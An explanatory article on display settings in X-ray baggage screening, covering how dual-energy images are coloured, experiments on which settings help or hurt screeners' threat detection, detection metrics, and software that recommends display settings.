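# Automated display recommendations in X-ray security screening: how they work, how they are tested, and how screeners rely on them under time pressure

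## X-ray baggage screening and the settings screeners can change

Airports, customs posts, government buildings and stadiums use X-ray machines to look inside bags without opening them. A security officer, called a screener, inspects the image of each bag and decides whether the bag may pass. Modern machines let the screener change how the image looks. One button removes the colour, another fades everything metallic to pale grey, and another brightens the dark regions. Manufacturers call these options image enhancement functions, but "display settings" is a more neutral name, since it is far from obvious that any of them helps a person find a weapon.

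Software can suggest a display setting to the screener or apply one before the image appears. Either kind of display recommendation is useful only if the chosen view makes threats easier to find, and a screener with a queue waiting may look only at that view. Evaluating both effects requires some knowledge of what the machine measures, how each setting processes the measurements, and how researchers score screeners' decisions.

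### From the scanner to the screen

A conveyor belt carries the bag through a beam of X-rays, and detectors on the far side record how much of the beam gets through. Dense or thick contents absorb more of it. A machine that uses a single beam energy records only this absorption and produces an image in shades of grey. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) describes the more usual arrangement, in which the scanner measures at two or more energies and software colours the image.

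The second energy lets the scanner tell materials apart. Absorption of low-energy X-rays rises steeply with atomic number (the number of protons in an atom of the material), while absorption at higher energies depends mainly on how much matter the beam passes through. A thick pile of paper may stop the same share of one beam as a thin steel plate, but the two will stop different shares of the other. Software uses the two readings to estimate an atomic number for each point of the image and looks up a colour for it.

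*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of eye-tracking research, describes the standard colour scheme. Orange marks materials with the lowest atomic numbers, including food, clothing and most explosives. Blue marks those with the highest, including guns, knives and all kinds of harmless metal objects, and green marks those in between. Denser regions appear darker and more saturated. Empty space is white, and regions that block the beam completely are black.

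Palettes vary slightly between machines, and those studied in *Do "Image Enhancement" Functions Really Enhance X-Ray Image Interpretation?* (Michel, Koller and colleagues, 2007) used red for organic material. The form of the underlying data matters more for display settings than the palette does. Each point of the image holds a material value that sets the hue and a luminance value that sets the brightness, and every setting operates on one or both.

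The screener then clears the bag or rejects it. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* that a rejected bag goes to a secondary search, typically a search by hand and a test for traces of explosive. Screeners reject a bag when they recognise a prohibited item or, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, when they cannot be certain that there isn't one, usually because too many objects overlap. Resolving that uncertainty is the most natural use for a display setting, since a different view might do so without anyone opening the bag.

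### Why the images are hard to read

*Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* (Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel, 2013) lists three properties of an image that make a threat hard to find. One is viewpoint. A knife lying flat to the beam has a recognizable outline, but end-on it appears as a short dark bar. Another is superposition, where other objects lie in front of or behind the threat. The third is bag complexity, which increases with the number and variety of objects in the bag.

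Dense electronics make superposition and complexity worse, and the same researchers measured the effect. They split 80 certified screeners into four groups that all screened the same bags, with the laptops either left inside or screened separately. Detection was much better with the laptops out. Some groups could also see each bag from five angles across 50 degrees of rotation. The extra views helped somewhat but did not make up for leaving the laptop in.

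Overlap also distorts the colour code. The material estimate at any point is an average over everything the beam crossed there, so an explosive under a metal tool can come out green, a colour that generally indicates neither weapon metal nor explosive. Overlap slows searches too, and the transparency of X-ray images can make this worse. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which heavy overlap lengthened searches more when the objects were transparent than when they were opaque. An opaque object hides whatever lies behind it, but when objects are transparent, the searcher sees all the overlapping edges and has to work out which ones belong together.

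Screeners also have to look for more than one colour, because explosives appear orange while guns and knives appear blue or black. People who search for two colours at once spend part of their time looking at objects of neither colour. This is some reason to offer a setting that shows only metal or only organic material, which makes the task closer to a one-colour search. The setting saves less time if the screener must then search the bag again for the other class of threat.

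Finally, real threats are very rare. In the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They answered "nothing there" more readily and looked directly at fewer objects before giving up. Many airports counteract this with threat image projection, a system that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught the item. In one published study of working screeners, 4% of images contained a projected threat, which is a low rate but far higher than that of real weapons. The system also records every projected threat, and much of what researchers know about screeners' performance on the job comes from those records.

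### How long a screener has

The best-documented inspection time is just under four seconds per image. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed 41 screeners at one international airport as they inspected 436,512 images over four months. Screeners who kept to the usual 20-minute sessions averaged 3.8 seconds per image, and those allowed to work for up to an hour averaged 3.6. Both groups worked in a separate room near the checkpoint, with a limit of 20 seconds per image, and sent 11 to 12% of bags for a manual search.

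Other estimates are similar but have weaker support, because they are general statements about the trade, whereas Buser and colleagues had logged times for individual decisions. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019) give an average of 3 to 5 seconds at busy checkpoints, so they showed each image for at most 4 seconds in a laboratory test. Donnelly and colleagues give around six seconds and add that times and limits differ between airports and countries.

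Time per decision also differs from the pace of the lane. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), which Buser and colleagues summarise, the median was 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, presumably because the count includes the waits between bags. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared the same screeners at the noisy checkpoint and in a quiet remote room. On images where they missed a projected threat, screeners had looked for about 0.6 seconds longer in the remote room. One Swiss research group produced most of these measurements at European airports, so the results may not apply where staffing or rules differ.

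A screener with four seconds per bag has time to view the original image and perhaps one other version, but not nine. This is the practical argument for letting software choose the second version.

### What the display settings do

The table lists the nine settings that Michel and colleagues examined. Where their name for a setting differs from the one used here, it appears in brackets. The tenth option is the original image, which is the machine's default colour image with none of these functions applied.

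| Setting | What happens to the image |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | The material value disappears and only brightness remains. |
| Lighter (luminance high) | Detail emerges in dark regions and fades in light ones. |
| Darker (luminance low) | Detail emerges in light regions and fades in dark ones. |
| Negative (luminance negative) | Brightness inverts while hue stays the same, so dense objects look light on a dark ground. |
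| Metal only | Metal keeps its colour and organic parts turn pale grey. Mixed points lose their organic share and turn blue. |
| Organic removed (organic stripping) | Metal keeps its colour and organic parts turn pale grey. Mixed points stay green. |
| Metal removed (metal stripping) | Metal turns pale grey. Mixed points lose their metal share, which can uncover an organic object lying under metal. |
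| Organic only | Organic parts keep their colour and metal turns grey. Each mixed point counts as one or the other, according to its proportions. |
| Local contrast adjustment (super enhancement) | The brightness of each point shifts in relation to its surroundings, until every region has a medium average brightness. |

The lighter setting uses gamma correction, which raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), to a fixed power. With a power of 0.5, chosen here only to simplify the arithmetic, two dark points at 0.04 and 0.16 move to 0.20 and 0.40, so the gap between them widens from 0.12 to 0.20. Two light points at 0.64 and 0.81 move to 0.80 and 0.90, so their gap narrows from 0.17 to 0.10. The setting therefore increases contrast in dark areas, such as the inside of a laptop, and reduces it in light areas, such as a thin plastic bag.

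The four material settings come in pairs that sound interchangeable but treat mixed points, which occur where objects overlap, differently. If a block of explosive lies partly under a steel bracket, removing the metal can show the whole block, but "Organic only" may hide part of it because points where steel dominates count as metal and turn grey.

All nine settings start from the same scan. They change how contrast is distributed or discard some of the data, but none adds information. Whether a setting helps depends on what is in the bag, which the screener does not yet know, and the measured effects differ sharply from one kind of threat to another.

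Screeners use these controls. Passenger Terminal Today, a trade magazine, reported on a Queensland University of Technology eye-tracking study of 39 professionals working at an Australian international airport. The researchers treated changing the view as part of the problem-solving the job demands.

### Viewing on computed tomography scanners

A computed tomography (CT) scanner produces a stack of cross-sections and combines them into a three-dimensional volume. The screener can rotate the volume, zoom in, and step through it slice by slice. Rotation addresses the problem of viewpoint, since a knife that appears end-on from one side appears flat from another. Viewing individual slices addresses superposition, because each slice shows only what lies in its own plane.

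Three-dimensional imaging does seem to help screeners find bombs in hold baggage. In *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025) found that, at equal image quality, screeners detected bombs better with three-dimensional images than with two-dimensional ones, though they took longer to respond. CASRA (2026), a security research centre in Zurich, notes in its summary of the work that the advantage was clearest for complex bags. An earlier comparison by Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger (2019), *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, suggested that rotation and slicing could compensate for the poorer image quality of the three-dimensional systems of that time.

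Donnelly and colleagues worry that a screener who spots something suspicious in an early slice may track it through the volume and miss a threat that appears later. They present this as a risk to investigate, and there is very little evidence on it so far.

Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*, describe a major shift under way at airports from two-dimensional images to CT. But Cani and colleagues report that the great majority of machines in use across all kinds of sites were still two-dimensional in 2025, because CT costs substantially more and takes longer. Software that recommends a view picks from a short menu on a two-dimensional machine, while on a CT scanner its choice includes an angle and a slice, and the screener can leave the recommended view with a small hand movement.

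### Advice about the view and advice about the bag

A display recommendation changes what the screener can see, while a diagnostic aid indicates that a bag may contain a threat or where the threat is. The object detectors that Cani and colleagues compared are diagnostic aids because they name a type of item and draw a rectangle around it. Some aids also determine which bags a person will look at. A manufacturer's representative claims in a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* that operators using one such system see only the bags that software has flagged.

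A diagnostic aid is wrong when it raises an alarm over a harmless bag or misses a bomb, and a search of the bag will reveal the error. A display recommendation can't be true or false, only better or worse than the alternative views, and the screener may not notice a bad one. If software applies "metal only" to a bag containing plastic explosive, for example, the explosive turns pale grey and the screener sees nothing wrong in the image.

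A display recommendation can also act partly as a diagnostic aid, whatever its designers intended. A screener who notices that the software picks "organic only" for some bags and the original image for others may start to read the choice as a hint that it has detected something like an explosive. Even so, evidence about one kind of advice does not automatically apply to the other. For example, an experiment that measures how often screeners obey alarms cannot be repeated exactly with software that only recommends a display.

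### Scoring a screener's decisions

Researchers test whether a setting or a piece of advice helps by showing screeners a set of images, some of which contain a threat, and measuring their hit rate and false alarm rate. The hit rate, H, is the share of threat images that a screener rejects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless images that the screener rejects. Researchers need both rates because a screener who rejects every bag has a perfect hit rate but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

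Signal detection theory, the standard framework for decisions of this kind, separates ability from caution. It treats each image as giving the screener some amount of evidence for a threat. Harmless bags produce a bell curve of evidence, threat bags produce another bell curve further along the scale, and the two overlap. The screener rejects any bag whose evidence passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves, in units of their standard deviation:

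d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The response criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A positive c describes a screener who wants more than middling evidence before rejecting a bag, and a negative c one who rejects readily.

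A hypothetical screener sees 100 threat images and 100 harmless ones, and rejects 80 of the threats and 10 of the harmless images. The hit rate H is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.10, so z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 2.12 and a c of about 0.22. The screener separates the two kinds of bag fairly well and leans slightly towards letting bags pass. If the same screener moved to a neutral criterion of zero while d′ stayed the same, hits would rise to about 86 and false alarms to about 14. If a study reported only the hits, readers could wrongly conclude that whatever had changed had improved detection.

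Field data often provide a hit rate but no false alarm rate. Airports can calculate the hit rate from projected threats, but they seldom know which of the other rejected bags were harmless. Both Buser and colleagues and Latscha and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they could not calculate false alarm rates.

Many baggage studies use another measure, A′, which estimates the area under the curve that hit and false alarm rates trace out as the criterion moves. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

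A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The invented screener scores 0.91.

Both measures are supposed to stay put when only the criterion moves. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this by asking 31 screeners to decide first normally and then more liberally. Both d′ and A′ fell under the liberal instruction, although nobody had become worse at the task. A likely reason is that some threats are much easier to see than others, which makes the threat curve wider than the harmless one. A third measure, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for the unequal widths through a ratio s, and it held steady:

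d<sub>a</sub> = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, s was about 0.5. With that value in the invented case, going from 80 hits to 86 adds ten false alarms instead of four. The screener's d<sub>a</sub> stays at 1.88, while d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.90. Sterchi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report d<sub>a</sub> alongside d′. Michel and colleagues, writing twelve years earlier, scored their display settings with A′ alone, so part of any difference they found between two settings could reflect a change in how readily screeners rejected bags.

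## What different display settings do to threat detection

In the largest published test of display settings, airport screeners did best with the original image. Michel and colleagues tested 443 cabin baggage screeners at one European airport, all with at least six months' experience, and randomly assigned them to ten groups. Nine groups each saw every bag through one altered setting, and the tenth, the control group, saw the original image.

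All the screeners judged the same 256 images of carry-on bags. Half contained a prohibited item, with 32 each of guns, knives, improvised explosive devices (home-made bombs) and other items. Each image disappeared after 10 seconds, and screeners could not switch to another view.

The display setting accounted for 46% of the variation between screeners in A′, a measure of how well they told threat bags from harmless ones. This share, called eta squared, is large by the usual conventions. Michel and colleagues withheld the A′ scores for security reasons, and their graphs have no numbers on the vertical axis, so readers can see which settings did worse but can't work out how many more threats a screener would miss.

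Eta squared doesn't show how much detection was lost in absolute terms, because it compares the differences between groups with the differences between people who saw the same setting. A value of 0.46 means that the group averages were spread about 0.92 times as widely as the individual scores within a group. The worst settings therefore caused a serious loss of detection if scores within a group varied a lot, but the loss could be small if those scores were within a point or two of each other. Michel and colleagues do call some of the impairments substantial.

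Random assignment can still put weaker participants in the same group, so the researchers retested everyone on the same bags, this time using only the original image. The ten groups performed alike. Group membership explained 2% of the variation, about what chance would produce, so weak groups are unlikely to explain the first result.

### Why the effect depends on the threat

The original image had the highest average score for all four types of threat. The choice of setting mattered most for guns, where it accounted for 64% of the variation in scores, compared with 43% for the mixed category of other items and 32% each for knives and explosive devices.

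Michel and colleagues explain most of this pattern by the material each setting removes, since items made of that material become harder to find. "Metal removed" substantially impaired the detection of guns and knives but had little effect on the detection of explosive devices, because their explosive is organic. "Metal only" had a large effect on the detection of explosive devices and little effect on that of guns and knives. They also suggest that "metal removed" may be a better choice than "organic only" because it keeps the organic material that lies behind metal.

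The negative image discards nothing but still made detection worse, so lost material cannot be the only reason some settings hurt detection. Detection was worse with the darker setting than with the lighter one, apparently because the darker setting turned most objects nearly black. Greyscale also lowered performance, though less so for guns. Michel and colleagues conclude that brightness seems to matter more to screeners than the colour code.

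Training might accustom screeners to a negative image, but it can't help them see something that a setting has removed.

Sterchi and colleagues found that A′ can fall simply because screeners become more willing to reject bags. But this shift is a poor explanation for the differences between threat types, because screeners did not know what a bag held before they judged it and so could hardly have applied different standards to guns and bombs.

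If software could identify the type of threat in a bag, such as a knife or a bomb, and picked the display setting with the best average score for that type, on these results it would pick the original image for all four categories. Any advantage from switching would have to come from differences between individual bags, such as how densely they are packed or which objects overlap. Michel and colleagues averaged over those differences, and they accept that a setting that worsens detection on average might still help with particular objects under particular conditions.

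### Hold baggage

The second experiment by Michel and colleagues tested 83 hold baggage screeners at the same airport. These screeners look mainly for bombs, since a knife in the hold endangers nobody on board, and many had more experience than their colleagues in cabin baggage. They judged 200 images, half of which contained an explosive device built by police experts. Because fewer screeners were available, the researchers compared only five altered settings with the original, in groups of 10 to 17.

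Screeners again did best with the original image, and the display setting explained 26% of the variation in A′. They did much worse with "organic removed" and with the negative image. *X-ray Imagery* (Schwaninger, 2005), a trade magazine article, adds that greyscale and local contrast adjustment lowered bomb detection slightly, while "organic only" lowered it substantially.

The "organic only" setting may remove details that help a screener recognise a bomb along with the clutter, which could explain its otherwise surprising result. The setting keeps organic material, the class to which explosives belong, but it turns metal grey, along with some of the organic material that overlaps it. Bombs also have other parts, such as wires, which Schwaninger says screeners need good image resolution to see.

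Later papers cite Schwaninger's article as earlier evidence and the 2007 paper as confirmation. The two almost certainly describe the same experiment and should count as one result, since both report 83 hold baggage screeners, the same five altered settings and the same task.

### Familiarity with the original image

Screeners train and work mostly with the original image. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage could therefore come from practice rather than image quality, and their experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Checking that the groups were equally skilled doesn't rule out the effect of practice, because all of them were equally used to the original.

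One way to separate the explanations is to test people who have never screened a bag. In *Screening Enhancements*, Ghylin, Schwaninger and colleagues did this a year later with 65 university students. Each student saw all six settings from the hold baggage experiment, in a rotated order, and had 10 seconds per image. About one image in five contained a gun, a knife or an explosive device. The students first practised on eight original images with feedback, then received no further feedback.

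Only the negative image made detection reliably worse than the original image did. Greyscale, local contrast adjustment, "organic only" and "organic removed" made no detectable difference, and no setting affected one type of threat more than another. Ghylin and colleagues conclude that familiarity is not the only reason the settings fail to help, since they did not help complete beginners either.

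That conclusion is sound, but the same data suggest that the original image's advantage comes partly from practice. Trained screeners performed worse when they switched from the original image to another display setting, whereas novices mostly did not. If the original were simply a better picture, novices should have benefited from it too.

The evidence for this is weaker than the number of students suggests. Each student's score for one type of threat under one setting depended on only six threat images, so chance strongly affected it. The students were also worst at finding explosive devices under every setting, which left less room for a setting such as "organic removed" to lower their scores further. Otherwise, it would be odd for a setting that fades organic material to leave bomb detection unchanged.

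Ghylin and colleagues also examined whether any setting makes people faster, which is part of the motivation for a view that shows only metal. They fitted a curve to the times at which students found threats:

P(t) = p × [1 − e<sup>−λ(t − t₀)</sup>]

P(t) is the share of threats found by time t, and p is the share found eventually. The delay t₀ is the time spent on everything except searching, such as deciding and pressing the key, and λ is the rate at which searching finds the threat. A setting that made threats stand out should raise λ. When students found a threat, neither λ nor t₀ differed reliably between settings. However, this result covers only 430 of more than 1,100 combinations of student, setting and threat type, because fitting the curve required at least four hits in each.

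### Greyscale, colour and cargo

An American test is harder to interpret because it apparently lacked the most important comparison. As Michel and colleagues summarise it, Klock (2005) had screeners inspect carry-on bags on an emulator of a Rapiscan scanner, a widely used make. Detection was worst with the functions that remove organic or inorganic material and with one called "high penetration". It was best with greyscale, "low penetration" and a proprietary contrast function called Crystal Clear. The effects again varied with the type of threat.

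Michel et al. and Ghylin et al. report that Klock did not include the original colour image, but Rogers, Jaccard et al. (2016), in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*, a review of software for inspecting freight, list a coloured display among those Klock compared. If the original was missing, Klock's results show which alternatives are least harmful, but not whether any of them is better than the default. The results do support the finding that removing material from the image harms detection, and they come from a different make of machine.

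Many cargo scanners use a single beam energy, so they produce grey images. Software can assign a colour to each shade of grey, which is known as pseudo-colour. People can distinguish thousands of colours but only a few dozen greys, so pseudo-colour might make objects easier to tell apart.

Michel and Mendes compared greyscale and pseudo-colour displays in a study described in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2013). Two groups of cargo screeners, of 15 and 16 people, judged 240 images before and after three months of training, one group in greyscale and the other in pseudo-colour. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on either occasion. Training clearly improved both groups' scores.

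With groups this small, only a difference of about one standard deviation or larger would have shown up reliably, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The result also has little bearing on colour in baggage images, where hue represents a second physical measurement, because pseudo-colour only shows the first measurement in different colours.

### What a second view could add

In all these experiments, people saw only one version of each image. The experiments measured how replacing the original with another version affected threat detection, which is what would happen if software applied a setting automatically and screeners looked at no other version. They did not test screeners who view the original and then press a button to change the display, and so have two images of the bag to draw on.

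In 2000, the X-ray machines at Zurich airport used an opaque colouring method that covered parts of objects, so a gun that was obvious in greyscale could be hard to recognise in colour. Schwaninger tested 80 screeners there with greyscale only, colour only, or colour followed by greyscale. Screeners who saw only colour detected fewer guns and dangerous goods than those who saw only greyscale, but those who saw colour followed by greyscale showed no such loss.

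A second view can thus make up for a poor first one. Schwaninger does not report that seeing both versions worked better than seeing greyscale alone, so the study provides no evidence that two views are better than one good one. Zurich's new equipment, which arrived in 2002, also has transparent colouring and so no longer has the flaw that the second view made up for.

*The impact of greyscale inversion for nodule detection* (Thompson, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) tested alternating views more directly. Six consultant radiologists looked for nodules (small round growths) in X-rays of an artificial chest, using the standard image, the inverted image, or a display that let them flick quickly between the two. Flicking did not improve detection. The sample was small, and a chest has a fixed anatomy, unlike the contents of a suitcase, but the result is a reason not to assume that an extra view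 must help.

Changing the display setting might sometimes help screeners detect threats, because scanners can record more levels of brightness than a screen shows. Rogers and colleagues cite Chen's argument that most cargo scanners record 16 bits per point, or 65,536 levels, while a typical greyscale screen shows 8 bits, or 256 levels. The first picture therefore omits distinctions that the scanner measured, and a different brightness setting can reveal some of them. Chen judged several such settings by eye and preferred one that adapts contrast to each region. That setting may not help screeners, however, since a related local contrast adjustment slightly lowered detection among hold baggage screeners.

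Michel and colleagues planned to examine training records in which screeners chose and switched display settings themselves. These records could show whether certain sequences of views suit certain bags. However, screeners probably switch views when an image is difficult, so a simple comparison would make the settings they switch to look worse than they are.

No comparable experiment on CT scanners appears to exist. A test that fixed one view for 10 seconds would remove the rotation and slicing that distinguish these scanners. The results from two-dimensional machines do not show which starting angle or slice would be best, or whether the starting view matters much when the screener can easily change it.

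The baggage experiments also differed from checkpoint conditions. Their ten-second time limit was more than twice the average inspection time in the best field data, and half of the test images shown to working screeners contained a threat. With less time, a screener might benefit more from a view that removes clutter, or might have more trouble interpreting an unfamiliar one. The experiments did not vary the time limit, so they cannot show which would happen.

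### How often a recommendation has to be right

The experiments suggest that a bad setting can do a lot of harm, while the benefit of a good one is unproven. This imbalance matters when software replaces the original image. For example, screeners might catch 80% of threats with the original image, 84% with a well-chosen setting and 60% with a badly chosen one. These rates are invented because the real ones are secret.

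If the software chooses well for a share p of the threat images, the overall hit rate is

0.84p + 0.60(1 − p)

A good choice raises the hit rate by four percentage points and a bad one lowers it by 20, so it takes five good choices to offset each bad one. The software must therefore choose well five-sixths of the time to keep the hit rate at 80%. Choosing well 70% of the time would lower the rate to about 77%, and choosing well 90% of the time would raise it to 81.6%. This calculation assumes that false alarms stay constant, and a real evaluation would have to measure those as well.

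Software is more likely to help if it leaves the original image unchanged when its confidence is low. Suppose it leaves 600 of 1,000 threat images unchanged and alters the other 400, choosing well for 380 of them. Screeners would then catch about 811 threats, compared with 800 if they saw only originals. The five-sixths requirement still applies to the altered images, but the software can alter only those for which it is most likely to choose well.

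The requirement is also lower if screeners can undo a bad choice. The next table assumes that they sometimes return to the original image after a bad choice and then do as well as if they had started with it.

| Share of bad choices that screeners undo | Hit rate after a bad choice | Share of choices that must be good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 83% |
| Half | 0.70 | 71% |
| Four-fifths | 0.76 | 50% |
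| Nine-tenths | 0.78 | 33% |

The same software could therefore improve threat detection at one checkpoint and worsen it at another, depending on how often screeners check the original image. On these assumptions, the software's bad choices would not reduce threat detection if screeners checked the original every time, but they would have to inspect both versions of every altered image.

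## How software chooses a display setting for an image

Adjusting an X-ray image by hand takes longer than most screeners have. Woodell, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *Enhanced images for checked and carry-on baggage and cargo screening* that an operator can need a few tens of seconds to get a good result from one common sharpening method, while a whole inspection takes about four seconds. Software can adjust the image much faster, but it has to predict which adjustment will help before anyone has looked at the bag.

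Some software learns from experts which kind of processing suits which kind of image. Other software identifies which parts of the bag's contents probably matter and hides, fades or erases the rest.

### Learning from experts' choices

*A knowledge-based framework for image enhancement in aviation security* (Singh, Singh and Partridge, 2004) describes a system built at the University of Exeter that selects an enhancement algorithm for each luggage image. An enhancement algorithm recalculates the image to make it clearer, so each algorithm amounts to one display setting.

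To train the software, X-ray screening experts first choose the algorithm that best suits each example image. The software then calculates each image's viewability measures, which are numbers intended to capture how easily a person can read the image. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, learns to predict the experts' choices from these measures. When a new bag arrives, the software calculates the measures for its image, and the network recommends an algorithm. The 2004 version could recommend more than one.

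Singh and Singh (2005), in *Image Enhancement Optimization for Hand-Luggage Screening at Airports*, use 11 viewability measures as the network's input. A typical network of this sort first combines the measures, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>11</sub>, into several intermediate values h<sub>k</sub>, and then combines those into a score s<sub>j</sub> for each algorithm:

h<sub>k</sub> = tanh(Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ki</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>k</sub>)

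s<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> v<sub>jk</sub>h<sub>k</sub> + c<sub>j</sub>

The software chooses the algorithm with the highest score. The function tanh converts any number to one between −1 and 1. Without it, the two steps would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which could not represent a rule such as "use this algorithm for very dark and very light images but not for those in between". Training sets the values of w, b, v and c. In a made-up example with ten intermediate values and six algorithms, training would have to set 186 values, so the experts would have to judge many images.

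The Exeter software recommends the same display setting for any two bags with the same 11 values, even if one holds a bomb and the other a radio. Its network doesn't have to recognise any object to choose a setting, so the software is closer to pure display recommendation than most later designs.

Most of the works on enhancement that Singh and Singh cite concern sharpening, contrast and edges, including a method developed for mammograms. None covers scanner buttons such as "metal only", so their software probably chose among algorithms of the first type. If so, its mistakes would tend to be milder than those of software that picks among material settings like "metal only", which can fade a bomb to a pale grey that is effectively invisible. A bomb that is badly sharpened still shows on the screen.

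On test images, Singh and Singh found the network's choices "substantially superior" to applying one fixed algorithm to every image. They counted a choice as correct when it matched the judgement of human experts, so the result measures agreement with experts (who may not agree with each other), not how many threats screeners find.

The fixed algorithm is also a weaker baseline than it may seem, because the original image outperformed every fixed alternative in the experiments by Michel and colleagues. A checkpoint would need a comparison with the original image.

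Singh and colleagues also use the viewability measures to check whether the processed image is "really enhanced". If it is not, the obvious response is to show the original. The check is useful only if a better score means that a person can see more.

### When the score and the screener disagree

Contrast, entropy and edge strength are three common ways to put a number on the clarity of an image. They serve here as illustrations, and the Exeter measures may differ from them. For an image of N points with brightness x<sub>i</sub> between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and average brightness m, contrast can be the standard deviation:

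C = √[(1/N) Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − m)²]

Entropy describes how evenly the points spread over the available brightness levels. If a share p<sub>k</sub> of the points has level k, then

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log₂ p<sub>k</sub>

Edge strength is the average steepness of the brightness changes, where g<sub>x</sub> and g<sub>y</sub> are the horizontal and vertical differences between neighbouring points:

E = (1/N) Σ √(g<sub>x</sub>² + g<sub>y</sub>²)

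Turning an image into its negative changes none of the three measures. Inverting the brightness replaces each x with 1 − x. The average becomes 1 − m, so each deviation from it changes sign but not size, and C stays the same. H stays the same because each brightness level is replaced by its inverse, which has the same share of pixels. E stays the same because each slope reverses direction without changing steepness. Software that relied only on these three numbers would rate a picture and its negative as equally clear.

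Screeners don't find them equally clear. The negative was among the worst settings for trained staff and the only one that reliably hurt the performance of the novices Ghylin and colleagues tested. Schwaninger's article in Aviation Security International (2005) suggests why a measure of fine detail could miss this problem. Wires may be easier to see in a negative, but the image as a whole looks very different from what screeners are used to.

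A test in Tennessee found the opposite effect. In *X-Ray Image Processing and Visualization for Remote Assistance of Airport Luggage Screeners*, Zheng (2004) reports that 40 working screeners located the threat in 72% of negative images but only 51.5% of unprocessed ones. The unprocessed images were raw grey scans from a single beam energy, and the threats were low-density objects, such as glass and wooden knives, that barely showed up in them. Inverting these scans evidently helped, although inverting a modern colour image does harm. C, H and E would be the same before and after inversion in both cases.

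A display setting can also raise an image's score while hiding a threat. Suppose clothing at brightness 0.80 fills half of an image, electronics at 0.20 fill 45%, and a plastic blade at 0.74, lying on the clothing, fills the remaining 5%. A contrast function then stretches the range from 0.3 to 0.7 across the whole scale, turning anything darker black and anything brighter white. The electronics turn black, and the clothing and the blade both turn white, so the blade can no longer be seen against the clothing. The contrast score C still rises from 0.30 to 0.50.

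Entropy would reveal this mistake, because it falls from 1.23 to 0.99 when two brightness levels merge into one, so it helps to compute several measures. But all three can be misleading when an image is noisy, because fine random speckle usually widens the spread of brightness, fills more levels and adds steep steps between neighbouring points, while making a faint outline harder to follow. Zheng notes that many enhancement techniques make noise more visible along with the signal, so this problem can arise in practice.

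Some software uses such a score to tune an algorithm instead of choosing between several. Zheng describes a method by Munteanu and Rosa in which a search program tries many combinations of four parameters and keeps the one with the highest value of

H(I) × η(I) × E(I)

Here H(I) reflects the number of grey levels in the image I, η(I) is the number of points that lie on an edge, and E(I) is the intensity of those edges. The software must enhance the whole image to test each candidate, and Zheng considered the method too slow for real-time use. Faster computers have presumably eased that problem, but the scoring rule still favours more edges everywhere, including the edges of zips, chargers and coat hangers.

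*A comparison of image enhancement techniques for explosive detection* (2004) relies on these numbers to argue that airports must update their consoles. It compares old and new enhancement methods on 11 viewability measures and finds that some newer methods consistently outperform most of those in regular use at airports. The argument assumes that higher viewability leads to better detection.

It is sounder to check each quality measure against human judgments first, and Zheng set out to do this by comparing computed scores with screeners' evaluations. Most established measures, however, compare an image with a perfect reference version, which doesn't exist for an X-ray of a suitcase. Some measures need no reference, but Zheng judged that robust ones were still lacking, partly because too little was known about human vision to model it accurately.

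### Showing one slice of the image

Software can show only part of an image instead of making the whole image clearer. Abidi, Mitckes and colleagues (2003), in *Grayscale enhancement techniques of x-ray images of carry-on luggage*, call their version image hashing. Thresholds divide the brightness scale into bands, and each resulting picture, or slice, contains only the points within a chosen part of the scale. Light clothing might appear in one slice and dense metal in another.

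Slicing can also recover some of the detail lost when a scanner's 65,536 brightness levels are reduced to the 256 greys of a typical screen. Each grey in the full picture stands for 256 measured levels. If a slice covers a sixth of the scale and the software stretches it over all 256 greys, each grey stands for about 43 levels. Two materials that looked identical in the full picture may then look different.

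At first Abidi and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand and displayed a series of slices, each less cluttered than the last. They then automated the process so that software selects a single optimum slice for the screener. Most existing methods for setting thresholds require the number of groups in the image to be specified in advance, but this number is unknown for an unopened bag. The researchers therefore developed a metric to find both the number of thresholds and their values. They based it on the Radon transform, which adds up the brightness of an image along straight lines at many angles.

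In a thesis, Zheng tried a simpler rule and fixed the number of bands at five, six or seven. In one version, the Valley method, the software looks for thresholds that put roughly the same share of points into each band, because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Empty background made up 60 to 70% of the scans, so Zheng left it out of the calculation.

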